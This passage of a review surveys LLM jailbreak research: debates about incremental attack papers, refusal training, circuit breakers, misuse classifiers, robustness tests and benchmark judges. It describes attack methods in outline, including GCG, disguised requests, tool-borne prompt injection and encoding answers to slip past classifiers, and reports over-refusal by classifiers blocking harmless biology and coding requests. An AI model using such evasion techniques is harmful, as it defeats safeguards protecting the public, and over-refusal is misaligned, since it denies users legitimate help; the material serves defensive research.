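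The later papers also tested easy targets. In 14 of the 15, the newest OpenAI model in the main results was GPT-4 (2023) or GPT-4o (2024). When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on the same questions, they succeeded against GPT-4o 74.5% of the time on average, so breaking it reveals little about models that are harder to break. However, the 30 attacks are not a representative sample of the field, because Fang and colleagues included only text attacks previously tested on one of two standard sets of questions. This excludes the work on images and much of the work on agents.

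Their results also suggest that a 5% improvement may come from the test set-up and not from a better attack. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, some higher and some lower, even though Fang and colleagues copied the original conditions as closely as they could. Hong and colleagues found that an attack's success also varied with the assistant model that helped write the prompts, and that one category's lead over another could disappear when they left out a single method.

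Not all of the similarity between attacks is evidence for Rando, though. On average, 82.5% of the code behind each rebuilt attack was shared with the others, but the shared code does routine jobs, such as sending prompts to models and recording the answers, that even completely different attacks would have in common.

### Three replies

Rando's post also records three replies from colleagues. One was that even incremental work has value, because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely agreed, but thought the same people should, where possible, work on more promising problems, where they might make more difference. This is an argument about neglectedness, because it assumes that one more paper adds little to a crowded subject. Rando pointed to an agenda listing hundreds of open problems in AI safety, and did not single out honesty.

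Iyer and colleagues counted attacks and did not follow researchers' careers, so their data cannot show whether people who began with incremental papers went on to do something better. The growth of research on agents is consistent with people trained on chatbot jailbreaks moving to a newer problem, but also with newcomers doing most of that research. Rando's advice cannot have started the shift to agents, which was under way before the post appeared.

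The case for incremental work is weaker if AI can do it. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents outperformed more than 30 published attack methods. They mostly recombined parts of those methods and adjusted their settings, and rarely produced a new idea. A student may still learn a lot by improving an old attack, but such improvements are becoming easy to produce.

Another reply was that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work, so reviewers should help decide which papers are worthwhile. Rando thought this was a great point and suggested that researchers consult outside colleagues while planning a project. The novelty rate has the same problem because it depends on what authors say about their own attacks. A reviewer who applied Rando's criteria would probably accept far fewer than 1,133 of them as new, because a new role-play scenario counts as a novel attack in Iyer and colleagues'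 data but fails Rando's second test.

The last reply was that deployed systems are getting more robust. Rando agreed that this is true in practice, but attributed most of the progress to closed systems with many components, and said attackers had broken all of them in some way. Rando and colleagues argue that models may be doing much better against attacks on average, but not much better against the worst one.

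Fang and colleagues' tests support that distinction. Their 30 attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 and 30% against GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, but the most effective one succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1. The tests also count against Rando's explanation for the progress, because they show that closed systems cannot be the whole explanation. The most resistant model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run without a company's filters around it. The attacks succeeded against it 9% of the time on average, and half of them never succeeded, though one succeeded 82% of the time.

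All 30 attacks were public by the end of 2025, and most predate GPT-5.1. Resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticizes the now common practice of testing defences on a fixed set of old jailbreak prompts, which can make a weak defence look strong. A proper test needs an attack designed for the defence. A paper that supplies one can be worth writing even if it reuses old ideas, and it can meet Rando's first criterion if the defence's makers claim that it is robust.

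## How do refusal training and misuse classifiers work, and how robust have they become?

Developers can make a chatbot harder to jailbreak by changing how they train the model or by putting filters around it, and the best-defended systems use both. The clearest measure of progress comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's testers needed ten minutes to break one leading system's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. They have broken every system they tested. Adding filters also takes computing power and blocks some harmless requests.

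### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusal training usually starts with examples that pair forbidden requests with polite refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. Developers train the model to reproduce these responses, then train it further on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

A model can learn to refuse superficially. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A response that opens with an apology will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that opens with a word like "Sure" will most likely continue by helping. So training can turn most harmful answers into refusals by changing little more than how the model begins its response.

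Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this had largely happened. They compared chatbots with the raw models they were built from. The two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of harmful answers, but much more similar probabilities to the rest. The raw version of Meta's Llama 2, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to about two thirds of forbidden requests. When the researchers began its answers with an apology and the start of a refusal, the figure fell to about 2%.

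This helps explain why GCG, the automated search from 2023, works. It finds strings that make the model begin by agreeing, and the model then tends to complete the answer. Attackers can also write the opening themselves if a developer's interface lets them supply the start of the answer.

Qi and colleagues responded with a new kind of training example, in which a harmful answer has begun and the model breaks off and refuses. In their tests on a Llama 2 chatbot, this training cut the success rate of attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful answer from about half to less than 5%. GCG still succeeded in nearly a fifth of cases, so shallow refusals were only part of the problem. The team also proposed limiting how much customers' further training can change the first few tokens of a model's answers, where such training most easily undoes refusals.

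### Training on attacks and on activations

Developers can also train a model on attacks. They collect prompts that produced harmful answers, pair each one with a refusal, retrain the model, attack it again and repeat. This is called adversarial training, and researchers first developed it to defend against altered images. It takes a lot of computation with text because every round requires a new search for attacks, and the model may become resistant only to attacks like those in its training.

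Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, obtained results that fit this pattern. They ran 19 attacks with 100 forbidden requests and gave every attack of the same type the same number of tries per request. A request counted as jailbroken if any try worked. The table compares repeating the plain request with the most effective role-play attack and the most effective attack that disguises the request as part of another task.

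| Attack | Tries | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| Role-play | 5 | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request | 36 | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| Disguised request | 36 | 100% | 98% | 60% |

Role-play, the favourite jailbreak of early ChatGPT users, was less effective against the two newer models than asking directly. Luo and Han think this is probably because developers had trained the models to resist well-known personas. The same models complied with disguised requests most of the time.

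*Circuit breakers*, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, are meant to avoid this dependence on known attacks. They act on the model's activations while it writes a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. The developer needs two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Training then minimizes two quantities:

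- on harmful text, max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))
- on ordinary text, ‖h_old − h_new‖

Here h_old and h_new are the activations of the frozen copy and of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first quantity therefore pushes the model away from the activations that used to accompany harmful answers, while the second keeps its ordinary behaviour unchanged. If a jailbreak gets the retrained model to start a harmful answer, the text usually turns into nonsense. An attacker must then find a prompt that produces a harmful answer without the activations that the training disrupted.

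### Reasoning about rules and partial answers

All of these methods leave the model to pick up the rules from examples. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, which the company described in December 2024, teaches the rules themselves to models that reason in writing before they answer. It has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers.
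2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the reasoning and the answer, and OpenAI keeps the good examples.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains on what is left, so the model has to learn the policy in order to reproduce the reasoning.
4. In a further round of training, the second model scores new answers against the policy, and high scores earn a reward.

The reasoning lets a model try to work out what a disguised request is for before it starts to answer. OpenAI reported that its models became harder to jailbreak and also refused fewer harmless requests, whereas earlier methods had usually improved one but made the other worse. OpenAI also trained GPT-OSS-120B this way, which may partly explain why this downloadable model resisted published attacks so well in the tests by Fang and colleagues.

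Until 2025, refusal training mostly taught models to choose between helping and refusing. That works poorly for questions about biology or computer security that could come from either a student or an attacker. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to training for what it calls *safe completions*, where the reward depends on the content of the answer and much less on a guess about the user's intentions. An answer that breaks the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is, and among acceptable answers the more helpful ones get higher rewards. Someone who asks about a dangerous bacterium might get an explanation of how laboratories contain it, but not instructions for growing it. The model can still decline, but it scores better if it explains why and offers a safe alternative.

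Partial answers reduce the harm when a model misjudges a user. They also make it harder to say whether an attack succeeded, because an answer may contain some of what the attacker wanted.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Training-based defences add little computation once the model is in use, but developers have to repeat the training for every new model. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* points out that other defences often need extra computation for each answer, because they call a second model or run the first one several times. However, a developer can update a separate filter without changing the chatbot.

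Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is an early and widely used misuse classifier. Inan and colleagues built it by training a small language model on about 14,000 hand-labelled prompts and answers. It takes a conversation and a list of prohibited categories, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the category violated. A developer with different rules can edit the list. But labelling training data by hand makes it slow to cover new subjects or new kinds of attack.

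Anthropic automated this step for its Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the filter should block or allow. Language models used the list to write large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds. The team then varied these examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and added a large amount of harmless material to reduce false alarms. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second checks each answer as the chatbot writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

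In Anthropic's test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also led to refusals on an extra 0.38% of queries and added about 23% to the cost of running the model.

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, Anthropic's researchers first looked for attacks that still worked and found two kinds. Some scattered a request among harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble. Others had the model encode its answer so that it looked innocent to a filter that could not see the request. Both kinds tend to make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

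The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that examines each answer together with the request. This helped, but used 50% more compute than the old system. To reduce the compute, they added a lighter classifier that first picks out suspicious exchanges for the main one to examine. The lighter classifier doesn't block anything, so it can flag many harmless exchanges without disrupting users.

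In the final version, the first check is the probe on the chatbot's activations. For each token, it multiplies the activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If an exchange starts innocently and turns harmful later, a simple training rule would teach the probe that the innocent opening was suspicious. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then have almost no effect on training, while confident false alarms have a large effect. Removing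 either step made attacks on the resulting probe more successful.

Training examples are much harder to obtain for probes that detect lies than for misuse classifiers. A language model can label an exchange harmful or harmless by checking the text against written rules, but labelling a statement as a lie requires knowing what the model that made it believed at the time, which can't be determined from the text alone.

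The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The researchers compared four designs by paying people to attack them. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if, on more than five of eight target questions about weapons, it drew out at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries by attackers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
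|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system clearly uses less computing power, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities. Even if the new system were no better, there would be roughly a one in eight chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different chatbots, and the terms offered to attackers changed between tests.

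Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Nobody in the programme found one for the system that ran two classifiers in sequence either, but outside experts broke that system with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The new design accounts for little of the large improvement in refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. When the researchers rebuilt the old design for this comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Most of the improvement probably came from the choice of how suspicious an exchange must look before the system blocks it.

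### Why small error rates matter

Suppose people send a chatbot 10 million requests in a day, and 100 of these are serious attempts to build a weapon. A filter that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the other requests will block about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of blocked requests will be dangerous. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it would block 38,000 harmless requests, and only one blocked request in 400 would be dangerous. Catching all 100 attempts would barely change these proportions, because harmless requests are so much more common.

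An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are affected most. A filter with a rate of 0.05% across all traffic may have a far higher rate for microbiologists, whose ordinary questions resemble the ones it is meant to stop.

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms for Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model that it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only the harmless requests inside the margin. Requests that trigger the classifiers go to a less capable model, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

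Within days of the release, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating the vulnerability. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

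Anthropic had restricted biology even more broadly, blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions, second among the models compared. When blocked answers counted as failures, it fell to 56% and 94th place.

In August the company rewrote the biology rules to spell out harmless uses, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly get through, but virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still trigger the filter, so professional biologists are still largely blocked. Better rules cannot settle what to do when the same answer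 would help both a vaccine developer and a weapon maker, though they can remove mistakes about plainly harmless questions.

OpenAI made a similar choice. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the new safeguards against cyberattacks block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' safeguards did. The company expected the new safeguards to inconvenience harmless users too, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

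### How hard the best systems are to break

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. They broke one system in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while another took over seven hours and required them to invent a new attack. The institute attributes the greater robustness to extra layers of defence, including deliberative alignment and Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers find. Both techniques came from companies, so a count of academic papers may be a poor guide to where the protection came from.

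The fortyfold increase compares only two systems, both tested on biological misuse, which is among the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) called the time needed to break a model a rough measure and gave figures showing uneven progress. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Models that anyone can download have improved much less, since a user can cheaply train the refusals away and switch off any filter.

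More capable models are not automatically harder to break. In data from a public contest, differences in scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Davies attributes the gains in robustness mainly to the money and effort companies put into the problem. Ren and colleagues found that honesty has not automatically improved with capability either. For refusals, though, there is now evidence that targeted work makes them more robust, at least on the subjects companies choose to defend.

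The 2026 results are mixed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against cyberattacks, and could not verify OpenAI's final fix. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on filters, and without them the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the system card reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it patched those specific jailbreaks.

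With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI returned to training the model itself to refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous family. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, which shifts over-refusal toward those users and away from everyone else.

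Published attacks no longer work well on the best-defended models. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Attackers stopped by one company can switch to another's model, so the public's protection depends largely on the capable model with the weakest defenses.

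The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent given the types of attack used. FAR.AI recombined known techniques, while the UK institute's experts looked for new ones and could adapt them to the defences they faced. FAR.AI also ran its test after OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities found in the institute's earlier rounds.

Much of the academic evidence on combining defences has the same limitation. Luo and Han tested 15 defences that screen the request, modify it or screen the answer. They found no single best defence, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. However, they selected their test attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models, not against the combinations. They ran the main comparison on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that are easy to break, though they report that the defences also work on newer ones.

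Combining defences helps most when they fail on different attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if both missed the same ones. Anthropic's probe and separate classifier disagreed more often than two separate classifiers did, so adding the probe, which takes almost no extra compute, improved the result more than adding another classifier did. An attacker can still search for inputs that both filters miss.

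In October 2025 *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that most of the published defences it examined failed against attackers who adapted their methods to the defence. The best commercial systems now take more skilled work to attack this way than they did then, but some of that work can be automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

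## How do the benchmarks measure robustness, and did they draw researchers in?

A jailbreak benchmark is a test that lets researchers compare attacks, defences and models under the same conditions. Most benchmarks report an attack success rate, which depends heavily on the method used to judge whether an answer is harmful. Benchmarks probably did not start the boom in jailbreak research, because the number of papers was already growing before the main benchmarks appeared. They may have made later papers easier to write.

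### Four parts and a formula

A benchmark needs a list of forbidden requests, a set of attacks that disguise or add to those requests, target models, and a judge that decides whether each answer counts as a success for the attack. The judge is usually a program, because people can't read thousands of answers for every new attack.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the attack success rate for a forbidden request y as

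ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁ to x_N are the N prompts that the attack produces for that request, and f(xᵢ) is the target model's answer to xᵢ. The judge c returns 1 if the answer fulfills the request and 0 if it doesn't.

The result can change a lot with the choice of judge c. A lenient judge counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, a strict judge counts only complete, usable instructions, and a graded judge gives partial credit.

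| Type of answer | Number | Lenient | Strict | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees, then writes nonsense | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly useful | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complete instructions | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Overall score** | | **60%** | **10%** | **20%** |

The graded column follows the formula in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which scores each answer as (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2. "Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two scores run from 0 to 1.

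HarmBench's judge is more generous in one respect, since it counts a clear attempt to write a malicious program as a successful attack even if the program wouldn't run. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's safeguards had failed, regardless of how well it could program. Souly and colleagues were measuring how much an attacker would gain, so they treated a useless answer like a refusal.

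### From AdvBench to tests of agents

Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in July 2023, in the paper that introduced the automated attack GCG. It contains 520 harmful requests written by a language model, and its original judge searched each answer for typical refusal phrases. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the requests are for bomb-making instructions. A HarmBench co-author looked up 20 AdvBench requests on Google and found answers to half of them, so a model that complied would often give an attacker little beyond what was already available.

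*XSTest* (August 2023) tests for over-refusal instead, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. Several leading models refused many of them. According to the paper, the models had become too sensitive to particular words.

HarmBench followed in February 2024 as an attempt to standardize testing, because published results were hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. Where researchers cut off a model's answer could alone change the success rate by up to 30%. The benchmark has 510 forbidden requests, of which 110 come with an image and 100 with a background document. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though each attack did badly against at least one model. Larger models were no more robust than smaller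 ones from the same family, whereas Ganguli and colleagues had found in 2022 that models trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew.

Souly and colleagues released StrongREJECT in the same month. They had tried to reproduce an attack that reportedly succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but they mostly got vague or incoherent answers. StrongREJECT contains 313 requests whose answers a person could research online within an hour, which makes the models' answers easier to check.

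They also tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. They gave jailbroken requests to a model that had no refusal training left, so that any loss of quality had to come from the wording of the attack. They then gave GPT-4o ordinary exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality. Most of the 37 jailbreaks they tried produced poor answers, but an attacker who could pick the best one for each request would have got a nearly perfect score.

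*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) put more weight on reproducibility, with published working attack prompts and a public leaderboard for attacks and defences. It pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same subjects. For example, one request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally misused donations. About 45 of the harmful requests came from earlier collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, so agreement between these benchmarks is not fully independent evidence.

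Benchmarks for agents test prompt injection more than refusal. InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo, with 629, hide instructions in material that an agent receives from its tools, and check whether the agent takes an unauthorized action or leaks information. WASP runs similar tests on agents that browse the web, and separates attacks that merely divert the agent from those that achieve the attacker's goal. An attack's success is often easier to judge with an agent than with a chatbot, since a program can check whether the agent sent an email. But somebody has to build a realistic environment for the agent to work in, and Rando and colleagues point out that the amount of work needed to add tasks limits these tests.

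### The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI, has produced one of the most elaborate jailbreak benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on about 12,000 harmful prompts from an existing safety test. They looked for prompts that at least two models answered unsafely but that most answered safely, so that an attack would have some safe behaviour to break. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts in each of 11 subjects, for a total of 264.

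The team sent each prompt to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, once in plain form and again after applying known attacks. They implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the results because the judge could not handle it. The judge scored how far an answer presented the harmful act as acceptable and how far it helped someone carry it out. For most subjects, an answer counted as unsafe if it got the top score on either scale.

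Their main measure is the *Resilience Gap*, the share of safe answers to plain prompts minus the share of safe answers under attack. A positive gap means the attacks made the model less safe.

| Subject | Unsafe answers, plain prompts | Unsafe answers, under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
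| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 4.1 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |
| **All 11 subjects** | **11.1%** | **18.7%** | **7.6** |

The attacks had the largest effects on topics where models rarely gave unsafe answers to plain requests. Role-play and ready-made templates got unsafe answers 36% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a structured format did so 33% of the time. Encoding tricks and small changes to the wording succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time. Luo and Han, by contrast, found role-play nearly useless against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The studies used different models and versions of the attacks, so the ranking probably doesn't carry over from one set of models to another.

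The overall gap was 7.6 points, but the smaller and larger models differed sharply. The three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models recognized the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered prompts, or answered in a form that the judge did not decode.

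The judge also misclassified many answers in a sample labelled by people, passing 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and flagging 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report at least that share of all answers as unsafe, even if every model behaved perfectly, and the reported figure under attack was only 18.7%. The labelled answers must therefore have been harder to judge than the typical answer in the benchmark. The true error rate is lower by an unknown amount, but even a modest one could account for much of a 7.6-point gap.

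MLCommons has not published its attack prompts, because developers could train models to refuse those particular prompts without making them more robust in general. JailbreakBench's collection is open, so outsiders can repeat its tests exactly, but developers could also train models on the prompts to get a better score.

### Judges that disagree

*HarmBench*, *StrongREJECT* and *JailbreakBench* all compared several automated judges with human readers. In *JailbreakBench*'s test on 300 answers, searching for refusal phrases matched the experts' verdict only 56% of the time, while a Llama 3 model with suitable instructions matched it 91% of the time. In *StrongREJECT*'s sample, phrase-matching overstated the success of jailbreaks by 48 points on a 100-point scale.

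Better judges have not settled what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. AdvBench was the dataset the papers reused most often, despite its known flaws.

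Wan and colleagues then gave eight judges the same answers. They ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests against Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. By the human labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers, nearly all of them failures. But they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher labelled as successes. High overall agreement between judges can therefore be misleading when attacks usually fail, because the judges mostly agree on the easy cases.

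The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. HarmBench's judge counted more successful attacks on Llama 2, while OpenAI's moderation tool counted more on Llama 3. HarmBench's judge missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news, and OpenAI's tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The success rate also depended on the scoring threshold. When one judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a score of at least 3 counted as a success, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

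Large differences between methods remained when the judge changed. Wan and colleagues also tested a method that edits a model's internals to remove its refusals, and it scored at least 58 points higher than GCG under every judge. But an improvement of a few points may only reflect the paper's choice of judge. The human labels are also one person's opinion on two old models, so they are only a reference point.

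The same judge can do well in one study and badly in another. HarmBench's judge showed almost no average bias in Souly and colleagues' study, agreed with experts 78% of the time in Chao and colleagues' study, and missed 21 of the 48 successful jailbreaks in Wan and colleagues' sample. Researchers who adopt a published judge therefore need to check it on answers like the ones they plan to score.

### Why image attacks were easier to measure

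Rando and colleagues argue that these problems come from the subject itself. In the classic image test, an attacker may change each pixel only slightly, say by 8 steps on a scale of 255, and succeeds if the system gives the wrong label. Everybody can agree on the limit and the result. By contrast, a jailbreaker can write anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition. People who aren't experts struggle to say whether instructions for a bomb would work.

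Evaluating a defence is harder too. A defence against image attacks has to preserve accuracy on one task, but a defence for a chatbot might damage any of its many uses. If a developer filters answers with a program similar to the benchmark's judge, the defence can score almost perfectly while making the same mistakes as the judge. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

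Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to say which outputs a chatbot should avoid, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are answering the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to handle than attacks on image systems, since a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while an image system must label each image correctly. They also consider the objection that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. They agree that showing a real vulnerability is worthwhile even without an exact measure of harm, but want research that aims at scientific understanding to use narrower problems with clear rules.

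Their criticism applies less to tests with factual answers and expert graders, such as the weapons questions that Anthropic used for its classifiers. It applies most to broad benchmarks, which combine results on weapons, insults and fake news into one score.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Iyer and colleagues checked how much of the range of known attacks the benchmarks cover. They drew up a grid of four attacker aims and six techniques, and sorted 507 types of attack into its cells. The table below shows the number of attack types in each cell, with bold marking the cells that HarmBench, InjecAgent or AgentDojo covers at least partly.

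| Attacker's aim | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images or sound | Hidden in outside content | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Unauthorized actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover six cells, or 25% of the grid. HarmBench covers the four in the top row, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the other two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover no additional cells. No benchmark in the audit measures attacks that disrupt a service, although one published attack of this kind made models write up to 46 times as much reasoning as they needed.

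The 25% figure counts every cell equally, whether it contains one type of attack or 125. The cells that the benchmarks cover contain about 80% of all the attack types. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because a threat can be serious even if few people have studied it, which is reasonable for a company that wants to know whether its product is secure. For jailbreaks in the narrow sense, the top row matters most, and in that row the covered cells contain 364 of the 377 types. The grid is also approximate. Two benchmarks test for theft of information through outside content, but the grid lists no attacks in that cell.

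A covered cell may still be thinly tested, since HarmBench's 18 methods have to represent hundreds of types. The benchmarks also lack a common set of attacks. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still criticised researchers for studying attacks in isolation or comparing only a few. It tested 17 attacks on nine models and against eight defences, and found that defences easily stopped some simple attacks with high success rates. A ranking of attacks on undefended models may therefore be a poor guide to which ones matter in practice.

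### Did benchmarks cause the boom?

If shared tests drew researchers to jailbreaks, then building good tests might be an easy way to draw them to honesty. But the timing mostly suggests that shared tests weren't what drew them. In the database that Iyer and colleagues used, the number of attack papers rose from 3 in the first half of 2023 to 42 in the second, before HarmBench, StrongREJECT or JailbreakBench existed. After those three came out in early 2024, percentage growth slowed, from 76% in the first half of that year to 62% and then 53% in the next two half-years. The number of papers added each half-year did rise, but that would be expected whether the benchmarks helped or the growing field was attracting people for other reasons.

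HarmBench was a response to the growth in research. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that the literature on automated red-teaming had already "grown rapidly", and they found nine incompatible set-ups, which shows that researchers could produce many papers without a common test. Attacks that disrupt a service also became more numerous in Iyer and colleagues' data, although no public benchmark covers them.

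AdvBench is a stronger candidate, because it came out in July 2023, just as the count began to climb. But the same paper introduced GCG, so release dates can't show which of the two drew researchers in. Anyone who wanted to show an improvement on GCG had a reason to use AdvBench's test requests, so the attack may have made the benchmark popular rather than the reverse. Neither started the field, since Souly and colleagues cite jailbreak papers from February, May and early July 2023. Kostikova and colleagues' survey also suggests that security's share of research on language models' limitations had stopped growing by the middle of that year.

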